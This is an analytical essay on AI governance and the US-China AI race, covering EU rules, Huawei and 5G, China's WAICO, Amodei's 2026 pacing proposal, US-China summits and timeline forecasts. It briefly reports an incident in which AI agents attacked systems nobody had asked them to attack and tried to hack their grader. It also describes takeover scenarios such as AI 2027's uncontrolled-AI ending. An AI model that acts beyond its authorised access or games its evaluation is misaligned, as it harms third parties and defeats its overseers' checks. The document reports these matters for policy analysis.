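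These rules probably have more effect outside Europe than the high-risk rules do. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test or a summary of training data prepared for the EU also describes the model it sells elsewhere. Hiring software, which the high-risk rules cover, already differs from country to country, so its maker can add European safeguards to the European version alone. If so, the EU's delay of the high-risk rules leaves in place the part of the Act most likely to affect American companies' conduct outside Europe.

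The EU's weakness is that a developer can keep its product out of Europe. Meta did this in part with Llama 4, whose licence barred companies based in the EU from using its image-reading models. The American order that took Fable 5 away from customers in June 2026 showed that a foreign government can also keep a product out. So far the Act has had fewer imitators than the GDPR. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is like the Act in putting extra duties on uses that greatly affect people's lives, but most governments have waited to see how the European law works.

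### Huawei and 5G

China's Huawei led in equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and no US company sold complete mobile networks. If the leader in a technology sets its rules, China should have set the rules for 5G.

The technical standard came from 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India, with hundreds of member companies. Engineers bring proposals to a working group and revise them until nobody maintains an objection. If that fails, the group can hold a vote in which each member has one vote and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. Companies with 30% of the votes can block a proposal, but they need many allies, including competitors, to pass one.

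China had already tried to establish a mobile standard without allies. It developed TD-SCDMA for 3G networks, and China Mobile began using it commercially in 2009. Hardly any foreign network adopted it, although China had hundreds of millions of mobile users. The EU's large market gave it influence over companies that wanted to sell there, but China's gave foreign network operators no reason to buy TD-SCDMA equipment when the rest of the world used other standards.

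For 5G, Chinese companies worked inside 3GPP. The most famous dispute was over how to correct errors in radio signals. Huawei, backed by most of the Chinese companies, wanted polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan had invented. Qualcomm, the American chip designer, and many others preferred LDPC codes, which came from American research in the 1960s. At a meeting in Reno, Nevada, in November 2016, the companies chose LDPC codes for the data and polar codes for the short control messages that manage the connection, so Huawei got the smaller part.

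A company that holds a patent on something a standard requires can charge everyone who uses the standard, though it must promise fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. By common counts, Huawei declared about a seventh of all the patent families that companies called essential to 5G, more than anyone else. Companies make these declarations themselves and nobody checks most of them, so licensing income is a better guide than the number of declarations. Huawei said in 2021 that it would charge at most $2.50 per 5G phone, while Qualcomm's published rates allowed up to $13. In 2022 Huawei earned about $560 million from licensing all its patents, and Qualcomm earned more than $6 billion.

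None of this let Huawei decide who could build the networks. The United States had more influence over that, through its laws and alliances. Australia had excluded Huawei in 2018, before the strongest American measures. Washington put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make Huawei's chips. Britain had decided in January 2020 to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G network, but it reversed the decision in July because its security officials could no longer be sure of equipment that relied on replacement chips. British operators have until the end of 2027 to remove the Huawei equipment they bought. Sweden and Canada also imposed bans, but many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America kept buying, and in 2024 Huawei was still the world's largest seller of telecoms equipment.

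Huawei remained part of the standard despite the bans. A 5G phone in London still uses polar codes, and phone makers still pay Huawei for its patents. The American measures weakened American influence over the standard for a while, because engineers from American companies feared that talking to Huawei's engineers in a working group might count as an illegal export. The Commerce Department had to issue a rule in June 2020 to let the American engineers take part. Fang and Zhang raise the possibility that the ban on Huawei harmed American leadership of a liberal world economy.

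The company that was ahead in equipment won a share of the technical standard, but the United States, which was behind in equipment, persuaded or forced others to exclude the company. It could do this because it was ahead in chips and had allies who relied on it for their security.

### China's proposals for AI

China trails in AI models but has been much more active than the United States in proposing international institutions for AI. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes how China, which used to spread its standards mainly by exporting equipment, now also tries to write the norms. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, a few months after adopting an American one on safe AI. Neither is binding. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan covering topics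 including safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The plan names the UN as the main channel for global rules.

On the same occasion, Li proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Two months later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up WAICO in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according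 to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, counted 38 founding members. Neither the United States nor any EU country has joined.

The agreement takes effect only after three countries ratify it. China became the first when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on 6 November. According to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, members are to coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, share knowledge, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. A council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members must attend and two-thirds of those voting must agree. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and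 18 votes could carry a decision, which is less than half the membership. Magliveras thinks WAICO could in time produce binding rules, but it has not yet adopted any.

China has offered mostly practical help, including 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. For that reason, Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms. She describes it as a container for things China already does with individual countries, and expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 is more worried. He argues that organisations that train officials and bring governments together gradually shape what people regard as normal practice,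 and that members can then promote China's approach in more influential places.

Blablová's prediction is a Chinese version of the market-share argument, and open weights weaken it too, because they leave the developer little control. A Chinese model may still reflect some of Beijing's views, however. Basu points out that it might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) reverse the usual argument and expect rules to drive sales. They expect the spread of China's regulatory approach to make exporting easier for Chinese companies and more expensive for American ones.

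China's latest proposal was received less warmly. At the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, Xi Jinping offered to lead a BRICS community for open-source AI, with cooperation on large language models and training courses, and proposed a shared cloud platform. Outlook India's *Xi Unveils Five Initiatives As China Prepares To Chair BRICS* also lists plans for rules, covering standards for smart factories and the mutual recognition of engineers' qualifications.

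The summit's joint declaration does not mention the open-source community or the cloud platform. It calls more generally for wider access to AI, safety and reliability. ETV Bharat takes this as a sign that India, the United Arab Emirates and others have not fully embraced China's vision. But the declaration came out the day before Xi's speech, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone rejected the plan. China could have asked beforehand for the declaration to include the plan, and it may do so next year, when it chairs the group. The Indian Express's *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* notes that nobody has yet said which models the community would use, where the cloud would be or how it would handle members' data.

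### Washington's refusal and the UN

The United States has left much of this field to China. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that America rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to Basu, the administration has also cut the State Department's staff and money for cyber diplomacy and withdrawn from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Basu finds no American agenda in the Action Plan beyond countering Chinese influence.

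Most other governments did not follow Washington. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the panel's 40 members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. TNW reports that at the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good. The following week, Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

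The vote was a clear defeat for American diplomacy but changed little for American companies. Magliveras points out that neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding law, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. America can therefore ignore both without breaking any obligation. A technological lead makes it easier to prevent rules than to write them. America's lead did not win it votes in Geneva or New York, but together with the country's size it makes an effective global agreement without America almost impossible.

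### Sovereign AI and the use of both suppliers

Many governments are also trying to depend less on either country through what they call sovereign AI, meaning chips, data centres or models under their own control. India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises computing power and supports Indian models and datasets. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus in 2025 and published its training data and methods as well as its weights.

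Few of these programmes are fully independent. The Swiss, for example, trained Apertus on Nvidia chips. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes a White House estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power for AI, so most countries that want to train a large model need American chips and a licence that Washington can refuse. Sovereign AI gives governments more freedom over models than over hardware. A government can apply its own privacy law to a model in its own data centre, but it may not be able to train the next one without American permission.

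Other countries combine American and Chinese technology. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model that it built on Alibaba's Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Singapore's national AI programme based its models for South-East Asian languages on models from Meta and Google, and in 2025 it added a version based on Qwen.

Countries can combine the two as long as both suppliers allow it. Washington bars Chinese technology from the key layers of its official export packages and has warned countries against Huawei's chips. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* stresses, by contrast, that WAICO sets no conditions on members' political systems or values, which would naturally appeal to a government under American sanctions. Blablová thinks that Washington's sudden policy changes, including the brief licence requirement for Anthropic's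 models, may make China look like the steadier partner. Kumari worries that the United States and China will leave everyone else with little say, because countries without advanced chips and models may have to work within systems those two governments designed.

Smaller countries do better when they act together. The 27 members of the EU can make OpenAI publish a summary of its training data, which Singapore could not do alone. Even the largest member, Germany, has only about 84 million people.

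### Whether these advantages were leads too

A defender of the argument can reply that each successful rule-maker was ahead in something. The EU had one of the world's richest markets, Huawei had its patents, and the United States controlled the supply of chips. Perhaps, then, the cases confirm that those with a lead set the rules.

The reply is right that rules need power behind them, but it weakens the original claim that a country must stay ahead in AI. If a big market or a group of allies also counts as a lead, a government can get the rules it wants by joining a common market, sending good engineers to standards committees or maintaining its alliances, and it has less reason to sacrifice other aims for the best model. If "lead" is defined broadly enough, the claim that leaders set the rules becomes true by definition, since anyone who sets a rule must have been leading in some way.

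Defenders have a better answer. Step 3 is the claim that a lead is enough to set the rules, even if there are other ways to set them, so the GDPR does not directly refute it. But the GDPR does show that a lead may not be enough when someone else has another kind of power, because the companies that led the internet gave way to European regulators on privacy, at least in Europe. The urgency of the American argument also depends on the stronger claim that whoever falls behind loses its say. If the EU could bind Google without having a comparable company, the United States, with a larger economy and many allies, could bind Chinese AI companies that wanted to sell to Americans, even if China had the better models.

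AI could still weaken the kind of power that Europe used. Developers accept European rules because they want European customers, and the EU's share of world output, now about a sixth, has been falling. In 2018 Facebook could add another European user at almost no cost, so leaving would have lost it profit. An AI company that is short of chips could leave and sell the computing power it had used in Europe to customers elsewhere. If enough of those customers were waiting, leaving would cost it very little, and Europeans would have to decide how much privacy or safety to give up to get the model back.

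## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI down

In September 2026 the head of a leading American AI company asked for rules that would slow his industry down. President Trump refused, saying that America was ahead of China and had to stay ahead. AI companies had often cited the race with China when asking for fewer rules, so it was unexpected for one of their leaders to challenge the argument's conclusion that speed matters more than most other aims.

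### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

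His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thought that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

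He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need their governments' help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
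3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with reliable checks on compliance.

Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers could now study it. He believed "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He also said coordinated pacing need not end the US lead. To protect that lead, he wanted limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

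Amodei's main competitors backed him within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also supported the proposal, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a finished model keeps criminals from using it but does much less about Amodei's first worry, since AI would go on building better AI inside the companies.

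### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Trump answered the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (The Business Times, *'Whoever wins AI wins'*). He added that the government could put guardrails in place, but did not describe them. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, during a conference in Los Angeles and called the warnings a hoax. But Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps sensible and thought that outside evaluators could become a model for the private sector.

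David Sacks, who by then had left his post as AI adviser and was co-chairing Trump's technology council, objected in more detail. He accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an established company shapes the rules to keep newcomers out. Garekar quotes him as saying that any company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without asking anyone. Sacks added that AI companies already had a strong motive to be careful, because they would be liable if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

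Rules can protect established companies. If an outside evaluation cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the evaluation, while one with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Amodei asked for evaluators only at frontier companies, which would spare most start-ups but could still make it harder for a small company to reach the frontier. A speed limit has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leading companies while those behind can keep improving until they reach the limit. Anthropic was among the leaders, so this part of the plan would have restricted it more than most of its rivals.

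Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily also does not address the problem Amodei was trying to solve. If Anthropic slows down alone, its customers can move to OpenAI, and the world still faces whatever OpenAI builds. Liability gives each company a reason to avoid disasters, but no company can pay more than it owns, so a cyberattack costing hundreds of billions of dollars could bankrupt the developer and leave most victims without compensation.

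Some critics of Amodei wanted stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition could produce the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks and Karpf both distrusted Amodei's motives but drew opposite conclusions about the government's role.

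Beijing also rejected the proposal. A government spokesperson called it unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times described it as a plan to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The objection has some merit. Amodei wanted China to consider limiting the pace of AI development while America continued to restrict its access to chips, which Beijing might see as an offer to make its inferiority permanent. Stalin had a similar reason to reject the Baruch Plan.

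Amodei himself doubted that the two countries could agree on a speed limit. Pulling ahead in AI brings military advantages, so each side would want "ironclad" proof that the other was complying. He told CBS he did not know whether this was possible. Satellites can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### The Washington summit and the voluntary accord

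Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

The two governments nevertheless reached a modest agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The White House said that both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English list uses the term "AI".

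Neither side explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what the two would have to tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear, for example, whether America would have reported the Hugging Face attack. Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents escaped its control and attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

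According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters after the agreement that America would not be "putting on brakes". He said he did not want to open up American technology to China because America led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half.

On 29 September he signed a one-page White House accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised four layers of protection:

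- controls to monitor what their models can do and to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* adds that the signatories thought it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. For now nobody can enforce them, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, several executives who attended the White House meeting did not sign, including Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Palantir's Alex Karp.

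The accord adopted much of Amodei's first step but omitted the limits on speed in his second. At the ceremony, Trump said the race with China would have a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. That is the threshold version of the argument, although his Action Plan relies on the market-share version.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington's rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

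The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. In Xinhua's vaguer account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. No written statement from the talks contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

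The idea also had a precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described a much wider promise, covering all major military operations, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole.

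In the war on Iran, American forces struck 1,000 or more targets in a day with Maven's help. A single officer approving them one after another would have had at most about 86 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

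Compliance would also be harder to check than with the 1963 nuclear test ban. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software change could turn one into the other.

At the summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Bessent thought the military understanding did not conflict with the race because it had nothing to do with competition. That is probably why the two countries could reach it. An incident channel and a promise about military decisions would not set either country back in the race, whereas a limit on the pace of AI development would.

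The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that there was no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Observers expected the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

### What a six-month delay would cost

People who want to slow down see a lead as time that the leader can spend on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly for this reason. Their opponents reply that every month of delay uses some of the lead up, and that the leader may need all of it. How much a delay costs depends on what the follower does in the meantime:

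lead afterwards = lead before − (delay × follower's speed)

The follower's speed is 1 if it progresses at its usual rate, ½ if it progresses at half that rate and 0 if it makes no progress. The table shows how much of the lead remains after a six-month delay. The starting leads are roughly the figures given by Raschka (three months), CAISI (eight months) and Trump (12 to 18 months).

| Lead before the delay | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed | Follower makes no progress |
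|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months behind | level | 3 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |

A leader that works at half speed for a year loses six months of progress, just as it would if it stopped completely for six months.

Trump's estimate of the US lead makes a delay look least harmful. If America leads by 18 months, it could lose six months and still be a year ahead. The case against a delay is much stronger for someone who thinks the lead is three months, yet Trump gives the size of the lead as a reason not to slow down.

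Amodei has the opposite difficulty, because he hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than most estimates of the lead. If the lead is eight months, America would stay ahead through a 12-month delay only if China moved at less than two-thirds of its normal speed, and through a 24-month delay only at less than one-third. His claim that America can slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on chip controls and defences against distillation working far better than they have so far, or on China agreeing to slow down too.

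The first row changes if the follower can only copy. A company that learns everything from the leader's models can match them but not surpass them, so after catching up in three months it would have to wait for the leader to release a better one. The gap would then reopen while the follower copied the new model. A delay would therefore erase the leader's advantage only temporarily.

Chinese companies fall somewhere in between because they both copy and do original research. Musk's suggestion would affect them differently from a real slowdown. If American companies kept improving their models in private and released them later, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy, so the gap between the laboratories might grow even while the gap between public models shrank.

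If both sides slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, as the table's last column shows, and both gain time for safety. The third of Amodei's steps therefore matters a great deal, even though he thinks it is the hardest. But a rival's promise is worth little without checks. If China agreed to a six-month stop and secretly carried on, America would be in the situation shown in the second column while believing it was in the one shown in the last.

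### Whether racing is the danger

The sum above measures only the lead and leaves out the risk of disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to make disasters more likely, partly because safety research would have too little time to work. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they expect cooperation to bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, makes a related argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025): when governments remove safety rules to gain an advantage, their rivals do the same, and all of them end up less safe. He says the advantage is temporary because AI spreads quickly, while the harm from missing safeguards may last. As evidence, he cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure of a lead, but the estimates in months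 also suggest that rivals soon catch up with any one model. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. This is plausible for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI product, but less so for a developer that has to delay a model by six months.

The reply is that restraint by one side leaves the danger in place and lets the other side, which may be less careful, reach the dangerous technology first. Amodei accepts this as an argument against stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Bessent adds that attackers are using Chinese models and that the best defense is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

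A calculation with invented figures helps to locate the disagreement. An American official gives a safe American victory a value of 100 and a disaster, such as loss of control, a value of 0. If America races, the official expects a 20% chance of disaster and, if there is none, a 70% chance that America finishes first. If America slows down, the chance of disaster falls to 5%, but the chance of finishing first also falls, to 50%. The better choice depends on the value the official gives to a safe Chinese victory:

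| Value of a safe Chinese victory | Racing | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 × (70 + 6) = 60.8 | 0.95 × (50 + 10) = 57 |
| 60 | 0.8 × (70 + 18) = 70.4 | 0.95 × (50 + 30) = 76 |

The choice between racing and slowing down changes when Chinese leadership is given a value of about 36. People who think it would be almost as bad as a disaster should race, while those who think it would be unpleasant but bearable should slow down. Step 4 of the argument, that the leader's rules would be better than its rival's, is therefore not enough to justify racing. American rules would have to be better by enough to justify the added risk of catastrophe.

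The result also depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk. If slowing down reduced the chance of disaster only to 15%, the official should race unless a safe Chinese victory was worth at least 73. Amodei's belief that researchers could use a year or two well is as important to his case as his fear of the technology. It is also harder to test, because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI reliably safe.

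The evidence about China weakens the reply but does not refute it. Beijing does not seem to be racing to build superintelligence, so American officials have less reason to fear a sudden Chinese victory. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier regardless of their government's aims, and a long American pause would probably let them catch up.

Amodei's November proposals try to limit the drawbacks of slowing down by targeting the most dangerous activity. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, impose a general duty to pace development, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little human control. Companies could still sell and improve their products. But the drawbacks may shrink only slightly, because by Amodei's own account AI's growing part in AI research is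 the main reason for the recent acceleration, and limiting it would restrict the main source of the leader's speed.

### Arguments from interested parties

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues presented evidence that AI companies cite the race with China to argue against regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not rely on copyright exceptions, "the race for AI is effectively over". In August 2025 investors and executives, including Brockman, began funding Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It opposed Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York, and warned that state laws like his would help China win.

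Altman has not relied on the argument consistently. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By September 2026 he wanted to slow the development of frontier AI. He may have had good reasons for each change, since the technology and the competition had both changed. But China was competing in AI throughout, so the existence of a Chinese rival cannot by itself explain why he supported licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025.

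The companies' motive does not prove them wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources. American developers might lose ground under a badly written law, and Chinese companies might gain from it. CAISI, Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute measure the lead without selling the models, and their results support the claim that Chinese companies are close behind. They do not support the further claim that a particular safety test would let China overtake, which depends on how long the test takes. A test that delays a release by two weeks would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead, or less if the company can do other useful work in the meantime.

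The same standard applies to people who want to slow down. Anthropic gains if investors and customers believe its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, and it was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. Huang, who dismissed the risks, sold chips, and a slowdown might have reduced demand for them. Nearly everyone with detailed knowledge of frontier AI has money in it, so excluding people with a financial interest would leave few informed speakers. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' training runs could check some of their claims. This was the least controversial of Amodei's steps and may be the most useful, because Hassett and Altman both accepted it without settling how fast AI should advance.

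## Forecasts of AI's path and the strategies they support

Governments have to choose between speed and caution without knowing what kind of technology AI will become. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. The value of a lead, and so the case for protecting it at the expense of other aims, depends heavily on whether AI starts to improve itself rapidly, AI spreads slowly like earlier technologies, or progress stalls.

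### Rapid self-improvement

The best-known forecast of rapid self-improvement is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025. They follow an imaginary American company called OpenBrain month by month and admit that much of the story is guesswork. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AI takes over programming, then AI research, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

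The forecasters measure the acceleration with a multiplier, which is the speed of AI research with AI's help divided by the speed without it. In the scenario, the multiplier is 4 when AI becomes a superhuman programmer, 25 when it becomes a superhuman researcher and 2,000 at superintelligence. A short lead could matter so much because a company that reaches a multiplier of 25 three months before its rival makes 75 months, or more than six years, of ordinary progress in that time.

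Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario in which China steals the parameters of the best American model and stays nearly level with the United States. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States races on because China is close behind, and an AI that its developers cannot control kills everyone. In the other, the US government pools the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who find a way to control the AI. The United States has more computing power than China and can strike a favourable deal, but a small committee of officials and company executives ends up with power over the whole world.

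A lead is therefore enormously valuable in this forecast, but only to a leader that can control its AI and keep it from being stolen. This supports a strategy of guarding the models, keeping an advantage in compute and using some of the lead to work on safety. Expecting AI to improve itself rapidly does not by itself make moving as fast as possible the best policy, and the forecasters published a proposal in 2026 for pacing American AI companies.

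They have changed their dates several times:

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates programming in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year |
| January 2026 | AI automates programming in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
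| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, with Kokotajlo giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down |

The January dates come from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which cites The Guardian. They are the group's estimate, and Kokotajlo's own was somewhat earlier. The rows also use different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts programming as automated once a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

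Small changes in the evidence can move these dates by years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer a method that starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from that factor, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and full automation requires a factor of 9, the remainder has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings. Automation is then two years away if each doubling takes six months, or four years away if each takes a year.

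The November change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's own contribution is a multiplier of about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8), five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives a multiplier between 1.2 and 2.4. The estimate also covers only one company.

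### Slow spread

Kapoor and Narayanan published the main alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as the AI 2027 scenario. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world over decades. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, a company in the AI 2027 scenario develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect progress to depend on what people learn from using AI. In their account, someone invents a method, companies build products with it, people start to use them, and organisations and laws gradually adapt.

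Better models do not remove the obstacles in the later stages. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI can't speed up a safety trial or reorganise a hospital by redesigning itself.

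In this forecast, a lead in models is short and worth little by itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the same two researchers, says that rival states can match the best models within months because the main techniques are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Advanced chips are closer to such a bottleneck than the paper suggests, as Huawei's shortages show, but chip shortages have not kept Chinese companies more than months behind. As in Jeffrey Ding's theory, more lasting power would go to the country that uses AI most widely.

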